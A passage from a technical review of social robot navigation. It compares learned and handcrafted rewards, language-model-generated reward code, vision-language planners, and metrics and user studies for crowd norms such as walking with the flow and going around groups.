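| IQL | Human labels | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0% | 11.10 s |
| IQL | Tolerant of wrong labels | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0% | 11.06 s |
| IQL | SPLC | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% | 11.37 s |
| CQL | Handcrafted | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0% | 11.05 s |
| CQL | Human labels | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0% | 10.86 s |
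| CQL | Tolerant of wrong labels | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0% | 10.75 s |
| CQL | SPLC | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% | 11.18 s |
| TD3BC | Handcrafted | 82.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 13.70 s |
| TD3BC | Human labels | 62.2% | 7.0% | 30.8% | 16.74 s |
| TD3BC | Tolerant of wrong labels | 79.0% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 14.63 s |
| TD3BC | SPLC | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.90 s |

SPLC had the highest success rate with every algorithm. With IQL, it beat the handcrafted reward by 1.2 percentage points, or six runs out of 500. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. According to the paper, SPLC improved on every measure with IQL, but two of the other rewards led to faster crossings.

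The lead with TD3BC is too large to be explained by chance in the test runs, and the lead with CQL is very large. But the same handcrafted reward led to 36.4% with CQL and 93.4% with IQL on the same data. A reward that left out something essential about crossing a crowd would not have worked so well with IQL, so the problem seems to be how this reward interacts with CQL.

With CQL, all three rewards fitted to labels did much better than the handcrafted one, including the reward fitted to human labels, which Chen and colleagues describe as biased. The fitted rewards may have done better only because they had a more convenient scale or gave CQL more information at each step. One way to check is to write SPLC's three criteria directly as a reward with a similar scale. If a robot trained on that reward did as well, the labels and the transformer would have added little.

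Robots trained on human labels did worse than those trained on the handcrafted reward with TD3BC, and about equally well with IQL. Chen and colleagues blame annotators' subjectivity but do not report how often the annotators disagreed. With TD3BC, the robot trained on human labels collided slightly less often than SPLC's and ran out of time in 31% of runs. That could mean the raters valued caution over progress, which is not necessarily an error.

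None of the four measures in the table assesses social behaviour. A robot could score 100% on the first and still cut through every group of people it met. The paper's only evidence of social behaviour is a few example paths and a demonstration of a real robot passing five pedestrians without touching them. In some of the example paths, SPLC's robot heads for a less crowded area while robots using other methods enter a dense one. Steering towards open space is sensible, but it doesn't require any knowledge of what the people around the robot expect.

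### Are human raters worth the trouble?

Chen and colleagues replaced the human raters with a rule because labelling is expensive and people are inconsistent, especially when pedestrians move unpredictably. A rule labels a given pair the same way every time and can label as many pairs as the designer wants.

Labeling takes little time at this scale. Contractors in the Atari and robot experiments took three to five seconds to compare clips of one or two seconds. SPLC's segments are longer, but even at ten seconds per pair, one person could label 2,000 pairs in under six hours. Labeling time would matter more if every building needed its own labels.

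The better objection is that raters are inconsistent, but they can disagree because they want different things as well as because they make mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) introduces PREC, which groups people with similar preferences and learns a reward for each group. When each person had given only a few labels, its policies did better on three measures of overall welfare than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each person. This method suits a robot with a known user better than one in a station, which meets people from every group at once.

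Some apparent inconsistency may also come from how people think about risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated 50 possible outcomes for each robot action in corridors, doorways and other scenes, and generated choices from artificial teachers. Some teachers weighed outcomes by their probabilities, while others distorted risks as people often do. The program recovered the teachers' reward better when its model of how they chose was correct. This supports the warning in *B-Pref*, though real raters do not reveal which model fits them.

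The reward in those simulations includes a term for how far the robot makes pedestrians deviate from their paths, weighted nearly as heavily as the term for collisions. A labelling rule can use a similar measure. *SoLo T-DIRL* (Xu, Chakhachiro and colleagues, 2022) ranks human demonstrations by how suddenly pedestrians near the robot change velocity. SPLC could compare segments on this measure before comparing their progress, so that its labels reflect some of the disruption the robot causes. Another rule could mark down segments in which the robot splits a group, if the simulated crowd contained groups. An engineer would still have to think of each rule and decide its place in the order.

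## Can language models write or replace the reward?

Few engineers would think to write a reward term for a funeral procession or a tourist photographing a friend, but a large language model has been trained on text about both. The model could write the reward function before the robot is trained, assess the scene while the robot drives, or become part of the policy. Researchers have built systems of all three kinds, and engineers still decide much of what counts as good behaviour in each.

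### Writing the reward as code

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions as short Python programs. It starts from a simplified version of the reward in CrowdNav++, a prediction-based method by Liu and colleagues. This starting reward gives 10 for arriving, −20 for a collision and a progress term at every other step, but omits the original penalty for entering places where people are about to be.

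The progress term in the published code seems to contain a mistake. It takes the robot's distance from its starting point one step earlier and subtracts the length of its latest step, so it does not include the goal. A robot trained on that code would earn reward for being far from where it began, in any direction. The paper describes a term based on the distance to the goal, so the mistake may exist only in the printed version. The language model rewrites the seed anyway.

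The obvious way to improve a reward is to train a robot on it, look at the results and ask the language model for a revision. Eureka, a general-purpose method from 2023, does this, so it must train a full policy for every candidate reward. CARD, from 2025, discards some candidates before training but trains a full policy for each of the rest. EvoNav first puts its candidates through tests that need little computation.

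The language model begins by writing eight variants of the seed. A program scores them on 100 recorded scenes, each with ten different paths that the robot could have taken. At every moment, a fixed rule ranks the ten paths by success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward also ranks them, by the total reward each path has earned. The program compares the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

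ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of paths, and d is the difference between a path's two ranks. Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders score −1. The language model receives the average scores and writes new candidates by changing a good one, combining two or starting from scratch. After ten generations, a small policy trains briefly on each candidate, and the language model revises the code based on how that policy behaved. This happens 16 times, followed by three rounds of full training. Zhao and colleagues report that the search cost $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD.

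The table shows the results in the harder of Liu and colleagues' two simulated crowds. All four robots had the same network.

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Time spent where someone was about to be | Mean minimum distance to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ (handwritten) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18% | 0.44 m |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26% | 0.44 m |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20% | 0.42 m |
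| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71% | 0.42 m |

EvoNav's robot arrived more often and collided far less often than the robot with the handwritten reward, but it spent almost twice as much time in people's way. In the easier crowd, where pedestrians had equal speeds and fixed destinations, the success rate rose from 94.03% to 95.61%, while time in people's way nearly tripled, from 3.06% to 8.89%. Real pedestrians would probably have had to slow down or step aside for some of those intrusions.

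The size of the increase is a little uncertain. The intrusion, distance, travel time and path length figures for CrowdNav++ match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2022 to the second decimal place. Zhao and colleagues may have reused these figures, in which case a difference in how the two teams measured intrusions could account for part of the increase. The two-centimetre drop in distance is too small to mean much, especially since Liu and colleagues averaged distance only during intrusions.

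### Why did the robot get in people's way more?

The ranking rule that guided the early search is probably part of the reason, because it covers success, progress and collisions but not intrusions. Suppose the fastest of the ten paths cuts through a group. A candidate reward that ranked this path last, but otherwise agreed with the rule, would score 0.45 instead of 1. The early search therefore tends to reject rewards that penalize a quick, successful path for intruding on pedestrians.

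However, the language model did receive figures for intrusion time and distance in the later rounds, so it could have restored the missing penalty, but its instructions did little to encourage this. The stated goal in the opening prompt is "socially compliant" behaviour, but the design principles listed there are progress, avoiding collisions and readable code. The requirements in the prompt for refining a reward are progress, safety, efficiency, stability and proper handling of the end of a run. Starting the search from the full CrowdNav++ reward would show whether the language model keeps an existing intrusion penalty.

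Zhao and colleagues describe three patterns in the rewards that emerged. The penalty for closeness grows as the robot nears a person, the pull towards the goal grows as the robot nears its destination, and the robot loses reward for straying from the shortest path. An engineer could have written any of these. Discounted rewards already give the robot an incentive to push past people near the end of a trip, and the growing pull towards the goal adds to it. The penalty for straying applies even when the robot joins a lane that bends away from its goal or goes round two friends.

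In a separate comparison, success also varied with the language model, from 86.2% with GPT-4o-mini to 91.2% with gpt-oss-120B, while the handwritten reward reached 84.3%. So a language model can improve on a reward that experts wrote, at least by the measures it is asked to improve. But engineers still set the priorities through the ranking rule and the prompts, as they did through the rules that generated SPLC's labels.

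### Judging the scene while the robot drives

A language model that also accepts images, called a vision-language model, can look through the robot's camera and influence a conventional planner directly. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, added its advice to the planner's cost:

cost = α · (goal cost) + β · (obstacle cost) + γ · (w₁ · |v − v*| + w₂ · |ω − ω*|)

The planner evaluates many combinations of speed v and turning rate ω and picks the one that minimizes the objective function. The starred values come from the vision-language model, GPT-4V, which outputs a direction (left, straight or right) and a speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop). The software converts these words into numbers. To save time, the robot queries the model only when a detector finds a person, a gesture or a door.

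The prompt also includes instructions to move to the right when passing someone and not to obstruct other people's paths, so the designers still wrote the passing rule by hand, but in English. They could adapt it to a country where people keep left by changing one word, which is much easier than defining new penalty regions and retraining, as SA-CADRL requires.

The team tested four indoor encounters with one person, 21 times each. With the vision-language model's advice, the robot hit something, or an operator had to prevent a collision, in 7% of runs, compared with 26% for the same planner alone. Success rose by 27 percentage points on average, but 25 of those points came from one scenario, in which the person gestured for the robot to stop. The planner alone relied on a laser scanner and never responded to the gesture, while the robot with the model responded every time. Seven participants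 per scenario also rated the robot higher with the model, at 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.4 to 4.0 without it. Recognising a gesture is an advance over rewards based on positions and velocities, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that "left" and "right" may not be enough guidance when there are several groups.

GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer, by which time a pedestrian on a collision course may already have begun to dodge. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) reports delays from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, whereas a robot moving among people should update its movements about ten times a second. The paper describes a planner that keeps using the latest answer until a new one arrives. With a four-second delay, the planner would use the same answer for about 40 updates.

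### Scores that stay with people

*G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes old answers less harmful by attaching them to people instead of to the robot's movements. An instruction to turn right may be wrong two seconds later, but a judgement that a particular person needs room can remain useful while the tracking software updates that person's position.

Their vision-language model receives three camera frames, one second apart, and a list of detected objects with their distances and speeds. It gives each object a score from 1 for minor to 5 for critical to safety, 0 if the robot can ignore it, or −1 for a person worth following. Anything it has not yet judged gets a 3. The planner then uses a map in which the social cost of a point x is

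C(x) = Σ s · N(x; position, spread)

Each person's score s multiplies N, a bell-shaped bump around that person whose shape depends on their velocity. A score of −1 turns the bump into a dip that draws the robot along behind a suitable leader. The model also identifies the ground the robot may drive on and flags tracked distances or speeds that don't match the pictures. A faster check that doesn't use the model makes the robot respond when something unexpected appears in the path it will cover in the next 1.5 seconds.

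The team ran six trials of each method in a crowded 150-metre campus corridor. The supervisor's stops include those that kept the robot out of a car park.

| Method | Average time | Time within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Supervisor's stops over six trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner (DWA) | 392 s | 11.9 s | 2 |
| Social force model | 352 s | 4.4 s | 16 |
| Following people (PeopleAsPlanner) | 322 s | 8.1 s | 13 |
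| Network trained on walking videos (CityWalker) | 403 s | 16.6 s | 24 |
| Vision-language model choosing between paths (path-etiquette) | 518 s | 10.2 s | 21 |
| G2-Nav | 278 s | 6.9 s | 0 |

G2-Nav was the fastest method and the only one that needed no interventions, even though its queries took four seconds on average. Path-etiquette used the same vision-language model and was the slowest, so how a robot uses the model's judgement seems to matter at least as much as the judgement itself. Each method had only six trials, but the gap in interventions is wide. None of these measures concerns manners. The 0.3-metre limit applies to walls as well as people, and the team did not ask pedestrians what they thought.

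On the SCAND recordings, G2-Nav's planned paths were 0.55 metres from the human operator's on average. When everything was scored 3 instead of using the model's scores, the difference grew to 1.12 metres. With a simulated delay of four seconds, the system kept 82% of the improvement from the model's scores. The delay probably does more harm in live traffic, where a late reaction changes what people do next, because recorded pedestrians don't react to the robot. Liao and colleagues also report that the model sometimes gives every object the same score, which makes the robot overcautious, and that patterns on the ground can confuse the software that finds the drivable area.

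The prompt ties high scores to danger and has no instruction to identify which pedestrians are together. A designer could add a sentence about groups, but the map would also need a shape that covers the space between a group's members, like the convex hull in Katyal's reward.

### Training the model to navigate

*SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the vision-language model part of the policy. The model interprets the camera images, and a second network uses its internal representation of the scene to produce the robot's next five waypoints. The system first learns by imitation from internet videos, simulations and recordings of real robots. Its training data also include 825,000 explanations of navigation decisions written by a larger model, and 1.2 million images in which people marked where pedestrians may walk.

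Reinforcement learning then refines the second network with a handwritten reward. Its main term is

2 · σ((D − D*) / 0.5)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. D is the average distance, in metres, between the robot's path and the nearest ground where it should not walk, such as a road or a lawn. D* is the same average for an expert's path. If the two are equal the robot gets 1, and if it keeps half a metre further away than the expert it gets 1.46.

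Guo and colleagues compute this distance from a map of the ground, although they write that it also covers social distancing. The other terms reward resemblance to the expert's path, progress and even steps. The expert paths in this stage come from a route planner that follows the middle of walkways, so none of the terms depends on where pedestrians are. A robot that drove between two friends in the middle of the pavement could get the maximum reward. It learns the norm of keeping off the road and the grass, which matters outdoors but covers little of what moving through a crowd requires.

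The results for that norm are good. In simulated parks, streets, offices and a campus, SocialNav reached its goal in 86.1% of runs, compared with 47.8% for CityWalker, although a run with two collisions still counted as a success. In real streets, an office park and a shopping mall, SocialNav succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and CityWalker in 37. SocialNav also scored 82.5 for staying on permitted ground, compared with CityWalker's 36.1, but a failed run scores zero on that measure. Dividing by the success rates shows that in successful runs, SocialNav covered about 96% of the distance on permitted ground and CityWalker about 76%, so much of SocialNav's lead comes from reaching the goal more often.

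The reward strongly affected whether the robot used what it had learned. By the same calculation, the robot spent about 93% of its distance on permitted ground after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning without the main term lowered this to 72%, while the full reward raised it to 96%. The vision-language model stayed frozen throughout, so it still encoded where people may walk, but without the main term the network that chose the waypoints learned to take short cuts. Including a model that encodes a norm in the policy evidently cannot replace a reward that includes the norm.

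Conversely, when Guo and colleagues left out the explanations and marked images, reinforcement learning with the full reward brought no improvement in staying on permitted ground. They acknowledge that their reward relies on handcrafted rules and suggest that vision-language models could supply a richer one.

### Rewarding the right words

*SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) uses a different kind of reward. Its model takes an image and outputs text saying what the robot should do, such as turning slightly right at a slow speed. The reward measures how similar this answer is to a reference answer. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the program pairs each word with its closest match in the other text. Precision P is the average similarity between the answer's words and their matches, recall R is the same average for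 the reference's words, and the reward is 2PR / (P + R).

This gives partial credit to an answer that makes the same point in different words, but it can also give credit to a dangerous mistake. If the reference is "slightly turn right at slow speed" and the model answers "slightly turn left at slow speed", five of the six words match. Even if each match scores one and the wrong word scores zero, the answer gets about 0.83 before any rescaling. A correct answer in different words could well score lower.

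Kawabata and colleagues trained the model on 265 pictures, plus altered copies, and tested it on 60. Its answers were closer to the reference answers than those of models trained to match exact answers or individual letters, but the tests also measured similarity of wording. They consider both the model's answer and the reference answer socially acceptable in two of the cases they list as failures. The model is small enough to give 1.7 answers per second, about eight times as many as GPT-4o in their comparison. They have not yet tried it on a robot.

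### Does knowing the norm in words help with distance and timing?

A model that explains its actions sensibly may still choose a poor one. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) asked models to describe a scene, predict what people would do, explain their reasoning and choose an action. They varied the instructions, for example by telling the model to compete against humans, other AI systems or its own past self.

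On the same 60 test pictures, GPT-4o chose the reference action 33 times with no general instructions, 30 times with a plain description of its role, and 38 times when told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. Chance could explain much of that difference, but some small models the team had trained for the task varied far more. One of them, based on TinyLlama, got 43 of 160 pictures right when told to compete against other AI systems and 90 when told to compete against its past self. The pictures were the same both times. Its written reasoning was almost equally close to the reference, with similarity scores of 0.759 and 0.761, so a reward for good wording would hardly have distinguished the two versions.

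In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models understand space and movement. They took 60 clips from SCAND, each 2.5 seconds long, with an average of between six and seven people per clip. They then wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people are, how they move, and whether and how they interact with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each clip, and a model's score is the average share of human answers that match its own. The models also received a view from above with everyone's position marked, so they did not have to judge distances from the camera image alone.

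The models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, and all of them scored below a simple rule-based program and below the most common human answer. This supports G2-Nav's design, in which conventional software measures distances and speeds and the model interprets them. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to what a new system could do. The benchmark also tests whether a model can describe an encounter, which is easier than deciding when to start turning and how much room to leave. In VLM-Social-Nav and G2-Nav, engineers still control the timing and spacing by setting the speed change that "slow down" stands for, the width of the bump around a person and the weight of the social cost. Liao and colleagues set their weights by trying different values on a single recorded trip.

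## How can anyone tell whether a robot keeps the norms?

An engineer who tunes reward weights by trial and error needs a score to compare settings, and that score often contains the same quantities as the reward. Suppose one robot passes between two companions and another spends two seconds going round them. In a test that records arrivals, collisions and travel time, the second robot, which was more considerate, scores slightly worse. If a norm is missing from both the reward and the test, more test runs won't reveal the fault. EvoNav's rise in intrusions was found only because its tests included a measure of intrusion. SPLC's four measures could not have detected such a rise.

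### What do researchers measure?

*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) analysed 85 papers that proposed a navigation algorithm, out of 130 found in the engineering library IEEE Xplore and published between January 2020 and July 2025. Sixty-six of the 85 reported general measures such as success or path length, and 46 reported at least one social measure. Only 16 asked people who had been near the robot what they thought, and six of those also tested another team's algorithm. The review does not count how many tests took place in simulation.

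Most of the social measures concern distance. The four most common were the closest approach to a person, the share of the trip spent at an acceptable distance, a penalty for entering personal space, and the estimated risk of collision. A typical handcrafted reward already covers all four. Of the 33 measures Chhetri and colleagues list, two concern groups. They count how often a robot follows or overtakes a group, but not how often it cuts through one. No measure on the list compares the robot's direction with that of the crowd. Two others relate more closely to the norm of leaving people room. One measures how far pedestrians turn away from the direct line to their destination, and the other counts how often the robot passes in front of someone walking.

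Researchers are also largely free to choose measures that suit them. Of the 69 papers that used any measure, 36 gave no reason for their choice. Among the 26 papers that claimed to outperform their rivals, 22 based the claim on at most two measures or at most two rival algorithms.

### Four algorithms rescored

An earlier study shows how much a success rate can leave out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) retrained four methods under identical conditions and scored them on social measures as well as efficiency. The methods were CADRL; OM-SARL, the version of SARL with a map of each person's neighbours; GA3C-CADRL, a successor to CADRL that can take in any number of people; and RGL, a later method from SARL's first author.

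The study used seven scenarios. Four had five simulated pedestrians who, depending on the scenario, crossed a circle, walked between random points, or moved parallel to or across the robot's route. The other three had a single pedestrian whom the robot had to pass, overtake or cross paths with. The table gives results for the first four scenarios, with 500 runs of each.

| Method | Success | Robot's average time | Time within 0.2 m of a person | Time on course to cut across someone | Total travel time, everyone |
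|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 93.5% | 6.65 s | 0.40 | 3.54 | 154 s |
| GA3C-CADRL | 95.3% | 7.63 s | 0.15 | 2.45 | 152 s |
| OM-SARL | 93.3% | 7.15 s | 0.30 | 3.00 | 143 s |
| RGL | 94.3% | 6.61 s | 0.53 | 2.99 | 138 s |

The third and fourth columns are presumably in seconds, since the printed formulas would give shares no larger than 1. The success rates differ by two percentage points, but RGL's robot spent more than three times as long close to people as GA3C-CADRL's. RGL also had the lowest total travel time, so its robot seems to have delayed people the least even though it crowded them the most. A designer has to decide whether crowding or delay matters more, because no single score can determine that.

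Wang and colleagues considered a measure for groups but left it out because, they argued, companions walk so close together that a robot cannot get between them without entering someone's personal space. That argument holds fairly well at the 1.2-metre radius they recommend, but they tested with 0.2 metres to match the algorithms. At that setting, a robot that passes between two companions with 0.25 metres to spare on each side breaks no rule, and it loses no reward under SARL.

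They also measured which side each robot preferred. CADRL passed oncoming people on the right 95% of the time and RGL 61%. They attribute the difference to a reward term for the norm in CADRL and GA3C-CADRL. But they also write that all four methods shared one reward function, and at crossings RGL was more consistent, favoring one side 85% of the time compared with 60% for CADRL. The preference may well be an accident of training, like the preference SA-CADRL's agents developed without a norm penalty.

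### Eight principles and nineteen measures

A much larger group of researchers has since tried to agree on what to evaluate. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues (2025), grew out of a 2022 symposium. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is no worse, or even better. It sets out eight principles and separately suggests 19 computed measures. The table matches the measures to the principles as generously as possible.

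| Principle | What the robot should do | Suggested measures that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid harming people, other robots and the surroundings | Collisions, shortest time to collision |
| Comfort | Avoid annoying or stressing people | Distance to people, jerkiness of movement |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell what it intends | None |
| Politeness | Show consideration, for example by not cutting people off | None |
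| Social competency | Follow local norms, such as the side to pass on | None |
| Understanding others | Predict what others will do and accommodate it | Total travel time, in part |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or resolve a deadlock | Time spent stalled, in part |
| Context | Weigh the other principles to suit the place and task | None, though thresholds can vary |

Safety is the only principle with direct measures. Distance and jerkiness are at best proxies for comfort. A robot can avoid stalling by shoving its way through, so stalling less doesn't mean it is keeping the norms. Francis and colleagues say it is critical for a robot to know whether people are walking alone, travelling together or standing in conversation, but none of the 19 measures depends on this.

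Even a collision count can reflect the behaviour of the people around a robot as much as the robot's own. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

Francis and colleagues regard surveys of people who have just encountered the robot as the gold standard. But surveys are expensive, hard to repeat and prone to bias, so the researchers recommend using computed measures to screen out bad policies before testing them with people.

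### How could the three crowd norms be measured?

Neither list includes a formula for walking with the flow or going around groups, but the methods that reward these norms contain most of the parts needed to write one.

For flow, take the n people walking near the robot and average their directions, ignoring their speeds:

u = (1/n) · (v₁/|v₁| + v₂/|v₂| + … + vₙ/|vₙ|)

Here v₁ is the first person's velocity and |v₁| is that person's speed. If everyone walks the same way, u has length 1. If three people walk one way and one walks the opposite way, it has length 0.5. With v for the robot's own velocity, its score is

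alignment = average over the trip of (v/|v|) · u

The dot is the scalar product, so the score runs from −1 for moving directly against a stream of people all walking the same way to 1 for moving with it. On a street with two equal and opposite streams, the directions cancel and u is zero, even if the pedestrians form perfect lanes. The formula should therefore include only the stream nearest to the robot, which a clustering rule like HiCrowd's can identify. A robot with a destination upstream will score badly whatever it does, so its score should be compared with those of pedestrians who made the same trip.

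For groups, the simplest measure is a count. The robot splits a pair if its path crosses the line between them, and

split rate = groups the robot cut through / groups it passed

Katyal's team used a similar count to compare its robot with SARL's. A low rate can simply mean that the robot keeps away from everybody, though. To separate consideration for groups from general shyness, the test needs strangers who stand as far apart as the companions:

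consideration for groups = split rate for strangers − split rate for companions

A robot that responds only to the width of the gap scores 0. The students in the hallway experiment would score about 0.88 by this method, with the chairs counted as the strangers. The simulator's data show which pedestrians are together, but on a real street somebody has to judge this from signs such as talking and gesturing.

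The third norm, leaving room for what people are about to do, is best measured by what happens to those people:

delay imposed = sum over all pedestrians of (travel time with the robot − travel time without it)

A simulator can measure how much a robot delays pedestrians by running the same crowd with and without it, provided the pedestrians can see the robot. In the common set-up with an invisible robot, and in tests that replay recorded paths, nobody can slow down or step aside for it, so the measured delay is zero however rudely it behaves. Wang and colleagues switched to a visible robot when they measured total travel time. Even with a visible robot, the result depends on whether the simulated pedestrians react as people would.

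Real pedestrians cannot repeat a walk under identical conditions, so researchers have to compare averages over many trials with and without the robot. They can also measure

deviation imposed = average angle between each person's direction of walking and the direct line to that person's destination

and subtract the same average for a crowd without a robot, because people dodge each other too. The place where somebody leaves the scene can serve as the destination.

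### Does keeping further away earn better ratings?

These formulas still leave out what people feel, and distance, the most common social measure, is an unreliable guide to it. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (November 2026) tested eight controllers on the same small wheeled robot in a laboratory area of 4 by 5 metres. They ran each controller five times in each of eight scenarios, for 320 runs. Thirty volunteers walked around the robot and rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5, without being told which controller was in use. Friendliness meant following expected norms, such as keeping right and not cutting in front of people.

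When the robot overtook someone, the controller that came closest, at 0.23 metres on average, also had the lowest overall rating, 2.1. But in a narrow passage with a blind corner, the two controllers that kept furthest from people had the lowest ratings, 2.4 each, and each reached the goal in only one run out of five. Some controllers that spent much of their time within Hall's intimate distance were among the best liked. People apparently mind a robot that gets stuck in a passage more than one that squeezes past them.

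These are tendencies at most. After Trepella and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, ratings differed reliably only for naturalness at the narrow turn. Five runs per combination are enough to detect only large effects.

The results also don't cover reinforcement learning. The team had planned to include it, but most of the policies trained with social costs did badly on the real robot, and SARL could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. By contrast, in the simulated benchmark by Alyassi and colleagues, many learned methods did better than model-based ones in places such as doorways.

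### Can a formula predict comfort?

Time to collision seems to predict pedestrians' comfort slightly better than distance does, but still only weakly. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. An operator secretly steered the robot at 1.4 metres per second for half the volunteers and 2.8 for the rest. Over 158 trials, comfort averaged 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one.

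The team measured how strongly comfort was related to each feature of the encounter, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the strongest possible). The shortest time to collision scored 0.27, the closest distance 0.22 and the robot's speed 0.21. This fits the recordings of how pedestrians avoid each other.

Jafari and colleagues then combined six features into a formula that predicts whether a person is comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. It was right in 96 of the 145 trials with complete data, one more than if it had always predicted "comfortable". The formula carries some information, since 78% of the people it classed as comfortable gave such a rating, compared with 49% of the others. But the team chose the formula's thresholds using the same trials, so it would probably do worse on new ones. A planner that used its output as a measurement of comfort would often be wrong.

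The ratings themselves vary, which is part of the problem. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, another 2026 study, found them noisier in slow encounters than in fast ones. This matters because most test robots are slow. The robot in *RESONATE*, for example, never exceeded 0.6 metres per second.

### Learning the score from people

Researchers can look for the combination of measures that best matches human judgement. For *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people animations of 24 real runs, seen from above. A program sorted the runs into two clusters by people's ratings, then again by 11 computed measures. The agreement between the two sortings was −0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no better than chance. The best subset of the measures scored 0.54, but the team picked it from 2,047 subsets using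 the same 24 runs, so some of that agreement must be due to chance.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how people would rate a robot's trip. They collected 4,427 trips, all but 182 simulated, and also varied the surrounding walls. Raters read a description of the robot's task, watched each trip on video from above, and scored it from 0 to 1. The team removed raters who had skipped control questions or answered them inconsistently, which left 22 of the 49.

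The table shows how well several measures matched the scores on trips that the network had not trained on. The first correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, while the second compares only the trips' rankings. A negative correlation means that trips with higher values on a measure tended to have lower scores.

| Measure | Straight-line correlation | Rank correlation |
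|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Learned measure (SN26) | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The gap between the two figures for distance suggests that extra room helps when the robot is close and hardly matters once it is far away. SN26 does much better than any single measure, though it has the advantage of training on scores from the same raters. Its scores also depend on context. A robot looking for a fire extinguisher may pass closer to people than one carrying samples of a deadly virus, but it scores very low if it dawdles.

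But the network's inputs contain nothing about who is with whom. They include the distance to the nearest person, collisions and the number of people close by, so passing between two friends gets the same score as passing between two strangers at the same distances and speeds. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest training robots to maximise such a measure, but training on SN26 would no more teach a robot to go round the friends than training on the SARL reward would, even though the measure came from people.

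### What people do and what they say

Ratings can also miss effects that show up in how people walk. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) studied this with 45 people who repeatedly met a robot head-on in a hallway 2 metres wide while carrying out a mock inspection. The robot used five controllers that differed in what its movements signalled: nothing, its destination, a passing side chosen at random, or, in two versions, a passing side that adapted to the person.

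The two adaptive versions scored 5.7 and 5.8 out of 9 for competence, compared with 5.1 for no signal and 4.6 for signalling the destination. In a hallway, people already know roughly where the robot is heading and need to know which side it will take. Signalling any passing side, even a random one, also made people change speed less abruptly than no signal did. Yet people rated the robot that signalled a random side no more competent than the one that gave no signal, so a survey alone would not have shown this benefit.

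In a second experiment, 45 people walked while doing a distracting task. Clear signals still helped them walk smoothly, but again the ratings did not consistently reflect this. Goyal and colleagues also measured how early an approaching person commits to a passing side. This measure is a promising test of the third norm, because a robot whose path is hard to predict delays that decision even if nobody has to stop.

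### Delivery robots

Trials in everyday buildings can give less clear results. In *Look Further* (2026), 42 people encountered a delivery robot in a residential building. A version that detected people from further away made a better impression when it met them head-on. At a blind corner, only the safety ratings differed, and many participants said they had barely noticed the changes in the robot's movement. The longer detection range did not make participants measurably more efficient in either situation.

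Incidents with commercial robots on pavements are even harder to interpret, because companies seldom publish their robots' objectives. A report can show that a robot blocked a wheelchair user or drove through a family group, but not why. The reward may have lacked a term for the situation, or the robot may have failed to detect the people, followed a faulty map or been controlled by a remote operator. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the robot's objective and a record of what it detected at the time.
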